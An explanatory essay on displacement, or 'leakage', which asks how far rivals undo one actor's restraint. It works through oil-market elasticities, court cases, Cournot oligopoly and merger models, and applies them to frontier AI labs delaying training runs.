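# Whether One Actor's Restraint Is Undone by Displacement to Others

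## What does it mean for others to undo one actor's restraint?

Displacement is the increase in others' activity caused by one actor's restraint. Suppose an oil company decides on its own to pump 100 fewer barrels a day, and other companies respond by pumping 60 more. World output falls by 40 barrels a day. The displacement rate, which is the others' increase divided by the first company's cut, is 60%.

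The question arises whenever someone considers giving up a harmful activity that others can carry on. When a country caps its emissions, a landowner stops felling trees, a shop stops selling a product, or a government abandons a type of weapon, a critic can object that someone else will do what was given up. AI companies now argue over the same objection, because some of the people who build the most capable models worry about how fast the work is going. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of such companies signed an open letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

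### The displacement rate

Climate economists call displacement "leakage". The standard definition, used by the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, is the increase in emissions outside the countries that act divided by the reduction inside them. The same fraction applies to barrels, trees or computer chips. If this displacement rate is D, a cut of 100 units lowers the total by 100 × (1 − D).

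| Displacement rate | What others do after a cut of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, e.g. −20% | Cut 20 themselves | Falls by 120 |
| Zero | Carry on as before | Falls by 100 |
| Partial, e.g. 60% | Add 60 | Falls by 40 |
| Full, 100% | Add 100 | Stays the same |
| Above 100%, e.g. 120% | Add 120 | Rises by 20 |

The displacement rate, D, also determines how much an actor gives up for each unit by which the total falls. The amount is 1/(1 − D) units, which is 2.5 at a rate of 60% and 20 at 95%. Resources for the Future's policy brief *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* considers a country that cuts 100 tons of emissions. If 95 tons reappear elsewhere, the world is still slightly better off, though policymakers are unlikely to find that attractive. If 20 or 30 tons reappear, the policy is a good deal less efficient but still does significant good. So "somebody else will do it" can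 be true even when most of the benefit remains. It is a complete argument against restraint only if the rate is near 100% or there is reason to think that the others do more harm.

### Counting harm instead of units

If the 60 barrels that others add do one and a half times as much damage each, they do as much damage as 90 of the first company's barrels, and 90% of the benefit is gone. Write h for this relative harm: the harm others do with each unit they add, divided by the harm the restraining actor avoids with each unit it gives up. The harm-weighted displacement rate is then D × h, and the share of the benefit that survives is

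1 − D × h.

Restraint breaks even when D × h = 1. At a displacement rate of 60%, restraint does more harm than good only if the others are more than about 1.67 times as harmful per unit as the restrained actor. At 20%, they must be more than five times as harmful. At 100%, restraint reduces total harm if the others are less harmful per unit than the restrained actor and increases it if they are more harmful.

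A shift of production abroad is therefore not harmful in itself. Resources for the Future makes this point about factories, and adds that national averages can mislead, since a country whose industry is dirty on average may still have a clean plant. The relevant harm is the harm caused by the particular units that others add. That harm can also depend on the form of the restraint. An OECD working paper on manufacturing in 49 countries, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, found that carbon taxes and emissions trading raised both the volume of imports and the carbon per unit imported, while technology support and non-market rules tended to lower the carbon per unit.

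Nobody has measured the danger from AI development the way an engineer can measure the carbon dioxide from a ton of steel. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured even how far safety research reduces that danger. People who want a cautious company to stay in front, because otherwise a careless one will lead, are in effect arguing that h is well above 1. They may be right, but they still need to estimate D.

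### How the activity passes to others

In an ordinary market, others undo one actor's restraint mainly by responding to changes in price. When one seller withdraws, buyers compete for what is left, the price rises, and other sellers produce more because it is now profitable. Some buyers stop buying at the higher price, so other sellers usually replace only part of the cut. How much they replace depends on how strongly sellers and buyers react to price. Price changes can also undo restraint by buyers. The IPCC describes how countries that burn less fuel lower its world price, which leads other countries to burn more. Planting trees can have a similar effect. According to *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, an IPCC report, extra wood from large new forests lowers the price of wood and makes it less profitable to start or continue forestry elsewhere.

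Rivals can also buy or hire the inputs that restraint frees up. A company that stops drilling no longer needs its rigs and crews. An AI company that trains less may leave more chips, electricity or researchers available to others. This matters most where a shortage of those inputs was holding the others back.

Sometimes the owner sells the asset itself. A mining company that sells a coal mine can report lower emissions from the day of the sale, while the mine keeps operating under its new owner. If the mine's output does not change, the displacement rate is 100%.

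Where there are only a few actors, each may change its strategy in response to what another does. If one slows down, a rival might speed up because first place is now within reach, or ease off because nobody is pressing it. Economists call actions strategic substitutes if rivals do more when one actor does less, and strategic complements if rivals also do less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Either response can occur in the model, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each company would have anyway.

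Knowledge also spreads through publications, imitation of products and people who change jobs. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that lags behind in AI, where the diffusion of knowledge determines how long the country takes to catch up. A leader that stops making discoveries loses its lead as its earlier findings spread, but it also slows the others by leaving them less to copy.

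Others may also imitate the restraint, which lowers the rate, possibly below zero. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, an entry in a glossary on forests and carbon, allows for "positive" leakage, where people outside a project adopt its better practices. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar effect in recruitment, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but suspects that some recruits cite a practice mainly to fit in.

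Several of these routes can be open at once, and they need not point the same way. The displacement rate is their net result.

### Training a frontier model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude contains a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the long computation that adjusts them. It begins with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Later stages refine the model's behaviour. Frontier labs are companies whose models are at or near the highest capability reached so far.

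The main input is compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. According to Gan, a lab divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Few companies have enough for the largest training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. OpenAI needed many of those for its customers and experiments.

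A company that has all this might still hold back because more capable models may do more damage if someone steals their weights or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Extra time also lets safety research catch up. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and to work on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report.

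### Quantity and timing

For oil and timber, the relevant measure is quantity. If one company leaves a barrel of oil in the ground and another pumps one more, the two cancel out. For a new AI capability, the relevant measure is often the date when anyone first has it, and different actors' dates can't be added together the way barrels can.

Suppose the leading lab would reach some capability in January and its nearest rival would reach it in May, a four-month lead. The leader then delays its work by six months. If the rival changes nothing, the capability first exists in May, four months later than it would have. The other two months of the delay gain nothing because the lead was shorter than the delay. That isn't displacement, since the rival did only what it would have done anyway. If the rival instead speeds up and finishes in April, the gain shrinks to three months, and the lost month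 is displacement.

Even within a single lab, cutting research causes a less than proportionate delay. In Gan's scenario, a lab that puts half its compute into capability research takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the lab puts in a quarter instead, it takes 22.1 months, or about 23% longer. This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. The second is that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so halving compute reduces speed by less than half.

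### What the restraining actor makes good itself

Growing compute also lets a lab recover part of the time lost to a complete pause, with no rival involved. Gan's *Risk Ceilings* gives a formula for this self-catch-up, on the same assumptions. Research capacity doubles every year, so if the first year at full speed yields one unit of research, t months yield 2^(t/12) − 1 units. The whole 18-month course takes 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units. A lab that does no capability research for the first 12 months forgoes one unit and must make it up later, when its capacity is larger. It finishes when 2^(t/12) − 2 reaches 1.83, after about 23.2 months, so the 12-month pause delays completion by only about five months.

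The first milestone after the pause comes a full year late, so the answer depends on the capability in question. The lab could also choose not to catch up, whereas displacement to other actors is not its own decision. Its compute has quadrupled by the end of the year, and Gan shows that it could follow its original course exactly twelve months late with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, and use the difference for safety research.

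Anthropic's six-week delay was milder than a complete pause. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued and would offset some of the delay, though by no means all of it. The forecaster Eli Lifland is less hopeful in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's own catching-up probably explains at least part of the other 39 days or so, because Lifland's figure is for a delay during which research and development continued. The difference therefore shouldn't all be attributed to rivals.

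The offsetting increase can come before the cut. Oil producers who expect strict climate policy may pump more before it takes effect. Economists call this argument the green paradox, and Resources for the Future treats it as a kind of leakage over time. If the producers who pump more are the ones who later have to cut, they have undone part of their own cut in advance, whereas extra pumping by other producers is displacement.

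### What would have happened anyway

Calculating the displacement rate requires an estimate of what rivals would have produced without the restraint. Suppose the oil company's competitors pumped 200 barrels before its cut of 100 and 290 afterwards. If they would have grown to 230 anyway, the cut caused only 60 of the 90 extra barrels, so the displacement rate is 60% rather than 90%. Competitors whose output stays flat may also have displaced a good deal if it would otherwise have fallen. For this reason, IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry with a definition from the IPCC, measures reductions "relative to a baseline". The baseline is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the restraint, which nobody observes.

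Sato and Burke (2021), in *What is carbon leakage?*, describe a disagreement among witnesses to a committee of British MPs. Some said carbon leakage was plainly under way, while another saw no real evidence that it existed. According to Sato and Burke, they were talking about different things. Emissions from making traded goods had moved abroad, but China's industrialisation, cheaper transport and rich countries' shift towards services can all account for that. Leakage is only the part caused by differences in climate policy, and it is extremely hard to separate from the rest.

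Researchers try to reconstruct the missing baseline with statistics. The OECD paper on manufacturing uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. It estimates a median leakage rate of about 3% and an average of 14%. The two figures differ because rates vary widely between countries and industries, and are far higher in small open economies and in basic metals. According to Resources for the Future, forecasts made before a policy starts usually show more leakage than studies of what happened afterwards.

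Measuring the size of the cut also requires estimating what the actor would have done otherwise. Outsiders can make a fair guess for an oil field with a published production record. Anthropic's training delay is harder to check because, as TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. *Same Song, New Ticker* does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk, but the dates come only from Anthropic.

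## How much do others make up in a market with many sellers?

Economists calculate the displacement rate in a market with many sellers using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price rises by 1%. If the price of oil rises by 1% and producers pump 0.6% more, their supply elasticity is 0.6. If buyers use 0.3% less, their demand elasticity is −0.3. The calculations below leave out the minus sign.

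### A seller who cuts supply

Suppose the world uses 10,000 barrels of oil a day and a small producer permanently stops pumping 100 of them. At the old price, buyers now want 100 barrels more than sellers offer, so the price rises until the gap closes. With the elasticities above, each 1% rise in price leads other sellers to add about 60 barrels and buyers to use about 30 fewer, which narrows the gap by about 90. The price must therefore rise by 100/90, or about 1.1%. At that price, other sellers add about 67 barrels and buyers use about 33 fewer, so the displacement rate is about 67%.

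Suppose the producer making the cut has half the market. The others pump only 5,000 barrels, so they add 30 barrels for each 1% rise in price instead of 60, while buyers still buy 30 fewer. The price therefore has to rise by about 1.7%, the others add 50 barrels, and the displacement rate is 50%.

In general, write S for the other sellers' supply elasticity, m for their share of the market and B for the demand elasticity. For a cut that is small compared with the whole market, the displacement rate is

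D = (m × S) / (m × S + B).

As a seller gets smaller, m approaches 1 and D approaches S/(S + B), which is 67% here, not 100%. If a producer of only 100 barrels stops, other sellers replace 67 of them and the world burns 33 fewer.

The 50% figure assumes that the large producer keeps the rest of its output unchanged. If it closes one field and lets its other fields respond to the higher price, they replace 33 of the 100 barrels and its competitors replace another 33. The total then falls by 33 barrels instead of 50 because the producer offsets part of its own cut.

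### A buyer who cuts demand

Suppose instead that a small country burns 100 fewer barrels. The price falls, and each 1% fall leads other buyers to use 30 more barrels and sellers to pump 60 fewer. The price settles about 1.1% lower, with other buyers using 33 of the 100 barrels and sellers leaving 67 in the ground. The displacement rate is 33%, half the rate for the small seller.

A seller's cut and a buyer's cut move the price equally far, but other sellers offset the first and other buyers offset the second. In this market sellers react twice as strongly to price as buyers do, so more of a seller's cut is offset. The reverse would be true if buyers reacted more strongly than sellers.

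For small actors, the two rates always add up to 100%. If a country pumps 100 fewer barrels and also burns 100 fewer, the balance between the world's other sellers and buyers doesn't change. The price therefore stays the same, others have no reason to change how much they produce or consume, and the world total falls by exactly 100 barrels.

### Assuming that others replace everything

According to the formula, displacement is complete only if buyers ignore the price (B = 0) or if other sellers can supply any amount at the current price (S is infinite). Officials have nevertheless defended new mining by assuming complete displacement. In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management assessed four federal coal leases in Wyoming that would prolong the life of two mines. The mines produced 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of the country's coal, and burning that much releases about 382 million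 tons of carbon dioxide. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases was unlikely to lower national emissions, because other mines could meet the demand.

Two environmental groups sued. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court held that this "perfect substitution" assumption was arbitrary and capricious, which made the environmental review unlawful. The bureau had offered no data showing that other mines could fill the gap at a comparable price, and had itself written that the replacement coal would probably cost more. A government forecast it relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more in 2030 and the country used 16% less of it. That is roughly 0.3% less coal for each 1% increase in price, about the same as the oil buyers' response in the example above. The judges added that the assumption would have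 been irrational even with more data, because it contradicted basic supply and demand.

The state of Wyoming made a better argument, that the replacement coal would come from the same coalfield and be just as cheap. If neighbouring mines could expand that much at the same cost, S would be very large and the displacement rate close to 100%. The judges set this argument aside because the bureau had never made it itself. They didn't estimate the rate or require the bureau to use an economic model. They ordered the bureau to redo the assessment but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

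An agency that made the same assumption today might fare better in court. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews, as Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide "Substantial Deference" to Agencies* (2025) explains. ACOEL (2025), an association of environmental lawyers, describes appeals courts rejecting challenges to pipelines on that basis. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that judges can still insist on a review that is "reasonable and reasonably explained". Greater deference from judges doesn't make full replacement any more plausible as economics.

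### Estimates for oil

Researchers calculate displacement from estimates of how sellers and buyers react to price, because nobody can trace a barrel pumped in one country to a particular barrel left in the ground in another.

In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (2023), Prest, Fell and colleagues collected 21 published estimates of the demand elasticity for crude oil and nine of the supply elasticity. The averages were 0.33 for demand and 0.42 for supply, which give a displacement rate of 56% for a small producer. To reflect the uncertainty, they drew a pair of estimates at random 10,000 times and calculated the rate for each pair, which averaged 57%.

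They then accounted for how dirty the oil is, using data on 586 oil and gas fields. An average barrel causes greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide between the well and its final use. A barrel of the heavy, tar-like oil from Canada's oil sands causes 650 kilograms. Removing an average barrel from the market lowers world emissions by about 220 kilograms, or 43% of that barrel's emissions. Removing an oil-sands barrel lowers them by about 350 kilograms if the replacement is average oil. In that case the relative harm h is 520/650, or 0.8, so the harm-weighted displacement rate is about 46% instead of 57%. If the replacement also comes from oil sands, the reduction is 280 kilograms.

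Prest and colleagues repeated the exercise for nine kinds of removed oil and 17 kinds of replacement, with 1.53 million draws in all. Emissions fell in 98.68% of them. Their formula makes a high figure likely, because it can't produce a displacement rate above 100%, so emissions can rise only when the replacement oil is dirtier. Most of the emissions come from using the oil, and those vary little from field to field. The draws show that restraint very probably helps if the formula describes the market correctly, but they don't test whether it does.

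Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, studied Norway, which pumps about 2% of the world's oil and uses less than 0.3%. They set the elasticities of oil demand and of supply outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, at 0.5 each, and assumed that OPEC chooses its output to maximise its income. Under these assumptions, world emissions fall by 0.35 tons for each ton of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway leaves in the ground. Other producers' extra oil offsets 0.55 tons of the reduction, and people who switch to coal or gas when oil becomes more expensive offset another 0.09 tons. If Norway instead burns less oil, each ton of emissions it cuts at home lowers world emissions by 0.68 tons.

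Fæhn and colleagues still concluded that Norway should make about two thirds of its contribution to global emissions cuts by pumping less oil. Giving up the last barrels from an ageing field costs little because they earn little, whereas further cuts in Norwegian oil use would require expensive changes in transport. Lowering world emissions by five million tons through reduced consumption alone would cost more than twice as much as the cheapest mix of production and consumption cuts. A high displacement rate raises the cost of each ton saved, but restraint can still be the cheaper choice if what is given up was worth little.

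Their result depends heavily on how the rest of the market behaves:

| Assumption about the oil market | Fall in world emissions per ton Norway leaves in the ground |
|---|---|
| OPEC maximises its income (main case) | 0.35 |
| OPEC competes like other sellers | 0.38 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 |
| Demand twice as elastic as supply | 0.53 |
| Supply twice as elastic as demand | 0.20 |
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | 0.005 |

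In the last row, OPEC replaces whatever Norway withholds, so the price doesn't rise and buyers don't cut back. A single large supplier with spare capacity and a price target could therefore make restraint by everyone else almost useless. Holtsmark's *Supply-side climate policy in Norway* cites other research in which OPEC's reactions matter more than they do in the main case here. The simple formula doesn't cover such a supplier, because it acts strategically instead of taking the price as given.

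### Evidence from tax reforms

The elasticities in these studies come from earlier literature. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, by Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues in the Review of Economic Studies, provides a new estimate for sellers. It examines 84 changes in oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019, 54 increases and 30 decreases. A typical reform changed the rate by about five percentage points. Many oil companies work in several countries, so the researchers could compare what a company did where the tax changed with what it did elsewhere in the same years. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affects the whole company or the world oil price.

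A tax increase of one percentage point reduced spending on exploration by about 2.6% and the amount of oil discovered by about 4.3%. Among existing fields, output changed at unconventional ones, such as shale oil fields, but not at conventional ones. Ahlvik and colleagues also checked whether companies moved their exploration to countries with lower taxes. They found no sign of this, although the data on the smallest companies were too limited to rule it out.

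They put these reactions into a model of the world's oil fields up to 2100 and added a tax of 20 percentage points in OECD countries only. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, produces about 30% of the world's oil. Producers elsewhere offset 47 to 73% of the OECD's cumulative cut. The tax still achieved around two thirds of the reduction that a worldwide tax of the same size would achieve.

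The 47 to 73% displacement estimate comes from a simulation. Ahlvik and colleagues observed how companies respond when oil becomes more or less profitable for them. Their comparison between countries deliberately holds the world oil price constant, so it leaves out displacement from one country to another, which happens through that price. They estimated displacement using a model that adds a world market and an assumption about buyers.

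### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how strongly buyers respond to price. Ahlvik and colleagues get 47% with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and 73% with one of 0.2. The published estimates that Prest and colleagues collected allow a wider range, from 32% with the lowest supply elasticity and the highest demand elasticity to 82% with the highest supply elasticity and the lowest demand elasticity. That range leaves out demand estimates of 0.04, 0.05 and 1.21, which they discarded as implausible. With the average supply elasticity, those would have given 91%, 89% and 26%.

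The three studies have similar central estimates, but these aren't fully independent. For example, Ahlvik and colleagues took their range for demand from earlier work by Prest. If the literature as a whole misjudges how buyers react, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The share that others make up also depends on how much time has passed. In the OECD simulation, they offset only 16 to 37% of the cut in the first five years, because most existing wells can't produce much more at short notice. By 2100 they have found and developed new fields, and the rate is 58 to 82%. Buyers also need time to react, since they have to replace cars, heating systems and machinery. Ahlvik and colleagues kept the demand elasticity constant but acknowledge that buyers will probably become more responsive, so their figures for the end of the century may be too high.

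Combining a short-run elasticity for supply with a long-run one for demand, or the reverse, would be a mistake. Prest and colleagues use long-run values for both, which suits a permanent closure. They also warn that electric cars may not lower the displacement rate. Drivers with an alternative to petrol react more strongly to its price, which lowers the rate, but falling demand may also leave more producers with oil they could profitably pump after a small price rise, which would raise it.

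Estimates in tons of emissions also depend on which oil replaces the lost barrels and on the period over which researchers count the warming from methane, which is strong but doesn't last long in the atmosphere. Over 100 years, oil from the Permian Basin in the southern United States is about as harmful as the world average. Over 20 years, it is nearly as harmful as oil-sands crude. Closing Permian wells can therefore look ordinary or especially valuable depending on the period used, even if the number of replacement barrels is the same.

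### Limiting both supply and demand

If a seller's cut raises the price and a buyer's cut lowers it, a country can keep the price steady by making both cuts. *Efficient Climate Policy in the Presence of Free Riders* (Hoel 1994) analyses this for a group of countries that cooperate while the rest pursue their own interests. If every country took part, limits on supply and limits on demand would have the same effect, because the world can only burn what it extracts. When some countries stay out, the effects differ, and the group's best policy is generally to tax both production and consumption.

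Holtsmark explains that in Hoel's analysis, the best mix of supply and demand cuts depends on the cost of each, how much displacement each causes, and whether the group exports or imports fuel. Supply cuts raise the price, which benefits exporters, and demand cuts lower it, which benefits importers, so the best mix may change the price. A country that exports most of its oil, as Norway does, also can't match a deep cut in production with an equal cut in its own consumption.

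Private companies have even less scope to reduce demand along with supply. An investor can buy an oil well and close it, but Prest and colleagues see no obvious way for the same investor to reduce the world's demand for oil by an equal amount. A government can do so, for instance with fuel-economy rules.

### Buying the deposits that others would use

The economist Bård Harstad proposed in 2012 that countries wanting to limit emissions should buy foreign deposits and leave them unused. The proposal depends on which deposits they buy. Producers will extract oil or coal that is very cheap to extract whether or not the price rises a little. Others make up for a cut by turning to deposits that are barely worth exploiting, or that become so at a slightly higher price. If the countries own those deposits and keep them closed, a small price rise brings out no extra supply, which makes both S and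 D zero in the formula.

Fæhn and colleagues accept the theory but expect trouble in practice from unequal information, incomplete contracts and failed bargaining. These problems are easy to imagine. Because the owner knows better than the buyer whether anyone would have worked the deposit, the buyer may pay to prevent extraction that was never going to happen. A later government may take the deposit back and open it. Owners who know that the plan depends on their particular deposit can hold out for a very high price.

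Prest and colleagues discuss a more modest idea, in which investors buy oil wells or coal plants, retire them and sell carbon credits for the emissions avoided. The investors close sources that are still profitable, and other sellers are free to produce more in response. The credits would have to be reduced to account for this displacement. By the researchers' central estimates for oil, they would cover a little under half of the closed wells' emissions. If the wells were about to close anyway, the credits would be worth nothing.

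### Acting before the limits arrive

Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, argued that the green paradox, in which producers pump more before a climate policy takes effect, could make gradual climate policy counterproductive. If the owner of an oil field expects governments to tighten limits on oil use each year, they will expect a barrel to sell for less later, so they have reason to extract it sooner.

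Sinn's argument concerns policies that reduce future demand. Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, showed that a credible announcement of future limits on supply has the opposite effect on outsiders. If a group of countries commits to pumping less oil in ten years, oil will be scarcer and more expensive then. Owners outside the group therefore have a reason to save some of their oil for that date, which delays their emissions. But Ahlvik and colleagues note that producers who expect a limit to lapse may instead hurry to sell while the price is high.

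Early extraction may also not be a large effect. Expected low prices may speed up pumping at existing fields, but they discourage companies from opening new ones. Fæhn and colleagues cite work by Anthony Venables in which the delay in new fields offsets the faster pumping. In the tax data, Ahlvik and colleagues saw no change in exploration or production just before a reform. That is only weak evidence against Sinn, since companies may not have known about the reforms long in advance, and his argument was about a gradual fall in demand, not a production tax.

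In the simplest models of early extraction, owners eventually extract everything they have and choose only when. Prest and colleagues point out that in these models, a producer who permanently leaves oil in the ground causes no displacement in the long run, because others may pump their oil sooner but can't pump more in total. Prest and colleagues reject the assumption that all oil is eventually extracted, because it has little empirical support and because cheap alternatives may leave some oil unsold forever. Extraction of that remaining oil then depends on its price, so a higher price can again lead others to extract oil they would otherwise have left in the ground.

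## What changes when only a few actors can do the activity?

A small oil producer can sell as much as it likes without moving the price, but a company with only one or two rivals limits its output because selling more would lower the price. When a rival cuts back, the company will expand, but only until the lower price would lose it more on the rest of its sales than the extra sales bring in.

The French economist Augustin Cournot published the standard model of a market with only a few firms in 1838. As Daughety (2019) explains in *Cournot Competition*, each firm chooses how much of an identical product to make, and the total determines the price. The market is in equilibrium when no firm could earn more by changing its own quantity while the others keep theirs.

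### Firms that choose quantities

Suppose three firms each make a product at a cost of $20 a unit, and the price is $140 minus one dollar for every unit the three sell in total. A firm that sells one more unit earns the price minus $20 on it but loses about a dollar on each unit it was already selling. It therefore stops expanding when the number of units it sells equals the price in dollars minus 20. Each firm then sells 30 units, for a total of 90 at a price of $50.

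Now one firm commits to making 18 units instead of 30. If the other two stayed at 30, the price would be $62 and they would gain by selling more. They expand until they make 34 each, which brings the price to $54. The first firm has cut 12 units and the others have added 8, so the total falls by 4 and the displacement rate is 67%.

To get the general result, write a for the price at which nobody buys, c for the cost of a unit, x for the output of the firm that has committed itself, and n for the number of firms. Each of the other n − 1 firms makes q units, where q equals the price minus the cost:

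q = a − x − (n − 1)q − c, so q = (a − c − x)/n.

When x falls by one, each of the others adds 1/n. Together they add (n − 1)/n, and the total falls by 1/n.

| Firms in the market | Others add after a cut of 100 | Total falls by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 33 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |

The rate is higher with ten firms (90%) than it was for a small oil producer among a great many (67%) because the costs differ. Extra oil comes from more expensive wells, whereas each firm here can make any number of units at $20 each. If sellers with such constant costs ignored their own effect on the price, they would replace all of any cut. With only three firms, by contrast, a third of the cut remains.

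The rate doesn't depend on how strongly buyers react to price, as long as demand is a straight line. It also doesn't depend on the rivals' sizes. A small firm with higher unit costs adds as many units as a large one, which is hard to believe if the small firm's factory is already full.

The result also requires the first firm to commit to making only 18 units and keep to it. Once its rivals have moved to 34 units each, it would earn the most by making 26. Raising its output to 26 would undo part of its own cut, but that would be self-catch-up, not displacement.

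### Costs, capacity and new firms

Rivals are less willing to expand when each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. If the increase is a dollar per unit, the two rivals in a three-firm market replace 50% of a cut by the third, instead of 67%. In a ten-firm market, the nine rivals replace 82% instead of 90%.

A capacity limit restricts displacement more strictly. Daughety describes it as a vertical stretch in the curve relating a firm's output to its rivals' output. Past a certain point, the firm makes the same amount however much the others cut. If the two rivals in the example can make at most 31 units each, they add 2 units in total after a cut of 12, so the displacement rate is 17%. If they were already at full capacity, the displacement rate is zero until they build more capacity.

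New firms push the displacement rate up. Suppose each firm has a fixed cost of $900 a year on top of the cost of its units. At 30 units each and a margin of $30, the three firms just break even. If one leaves for good, the other two expand to 40 units each and make $700 a year after the fixed cost. That attracts a newcomer, which returns total output to 90 units and raises the displacement rate from 67% to 100%. If the newcomer needs five years to build a plant, the rate stays at 67% for those five years.

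A smaller cut may not make it profitable for another firm to enter. If one of the three firms cuts its output from 30 units to 18, a fourth firm could sell only about 25 units and would earn about $650, which doesn't cover the $900 cost. The rate then stays at 67% however easy entry is.

Having few firms also gives little protection against displacement if they compete on price and can make whatever buyers order. They undercut each other until the price falls to $20. If one of three firms leaves, the other two still sell at $20 and replace everything it sold. The total falls only when a single firm remains, because that firm becomes a monopolist and halves it. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, showed that when firms decide how much to produce before they compete on price, the outcome is Cournot's. His model therefore suits industries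 that have to plan production well ahead, but is much less suited to products that firms can copy at will.

### When a group cuts and others stay outside

If several firms cut output together, the share of their cut that other firms replace depends on how many firms are outside the group. In Cournot's model with straight-line demand and constant costs, r outsiders replace r/(r + 1) of the group's cut, so if two of three firms hold back, the third replaces half of their combined cut.

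Displacement can also undo half of the reduction when nine firms out of ten hold back. If those nine stopped completely, the remaining firm would have to grow to more than five times its size to replace half of their output. Whether it could do so depends, again, on its capacity.

Economists know this effect best from mergers. A merged company produces less than its parts did separately because it takes into account that each part's sales lower the price for the others. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, found that the merging firms may earn lower profits as a result, because outsiders respond by expanding. In the example with three firms, two of them earn $900 each before they merge, or $1,800 together. If the outsider stayed at 30 units, the merged company could cut its output from 60 to 45 and earn $2,025. But the outsider expands to 40 units, and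 the merged company also ends up at 40 and earns only $1,600. The outsider's profit rises from $900 to $1,600.

In the 1980 working paper version, Salant and colleagues calculated that a merger among equal firms loses money unless at least 80% of the industry takes part. Four firms out of five must join to break even, and nine out of ten must join before there is a gain. These thresholds assume constant costs. They note that rising costs may weaken the response of firms outside the merger, which makes mergers less unprofitable. For unequal firms, Reisinger and Zenger found in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* that the effect on price depends only on the number of firms and the smaller merging firm's market share.

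Firms that hold back for the public's sake are in much the same position as the merging firms, except that they weren't hoping to profit. They lose money by cutting back, the outsiders profit from the cut, and each outsider would earn less by joining them.

### When rivals cut back too

Rivals expand in these examples because the firms' outputs are strategic substitutes. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) call firms' actions strategic substitutes when more aggressive behaviour by one firm, such as a higher output or a lower price, reduces the profit its rivals would gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves. The actions are strategic complements when it increases that profit.

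Even when firms compete on quantity, their outputs can be complements, meaning that one firm's cut leads the other to cut too. Suppose buyers spend $100 in total on a product whatever its price. In equilibrium, a firm that makes it for $1 a unit sells 24 units, and a rival that makes it for $1.50 sells 16. The smaller firm then commits to selling only 9. The larger firm already has most of the market, and it can now take a bigger share of the same $100 with less output. Its most profitable output falls from 24 to 21. The smaller firm's cut of 7 units leads the larger one to cut 3, so the displacement rate is about −43%.

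If the larger firm cuts 3 units instead, the smaller one adds about 0.4, a displacement rate of 14%. In this market, then, the larger firm cuts back when the smaller one does, but the smaller firm expands slightly when the larger one cuts back. The same arithmetic describes a contest in which two rivals spend money to win shares of a fixed prize.

Complementary actions don't always make the rate negative. For example, two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each loses ten customers for every dollar it adds to its price. Five of those customers go to the rival and five stop buying. One firm raises its price by $2. If the rival kept its own price, it would gain 10 of the 20 lost customers, a rate of 50%. With constant unit costs, however, the rival's most profitable response is to raise its price too, by 50 cents. It then gains only 5 customers, and the first firm loses 17.5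 instead of 20, so the rate drops to 29%.

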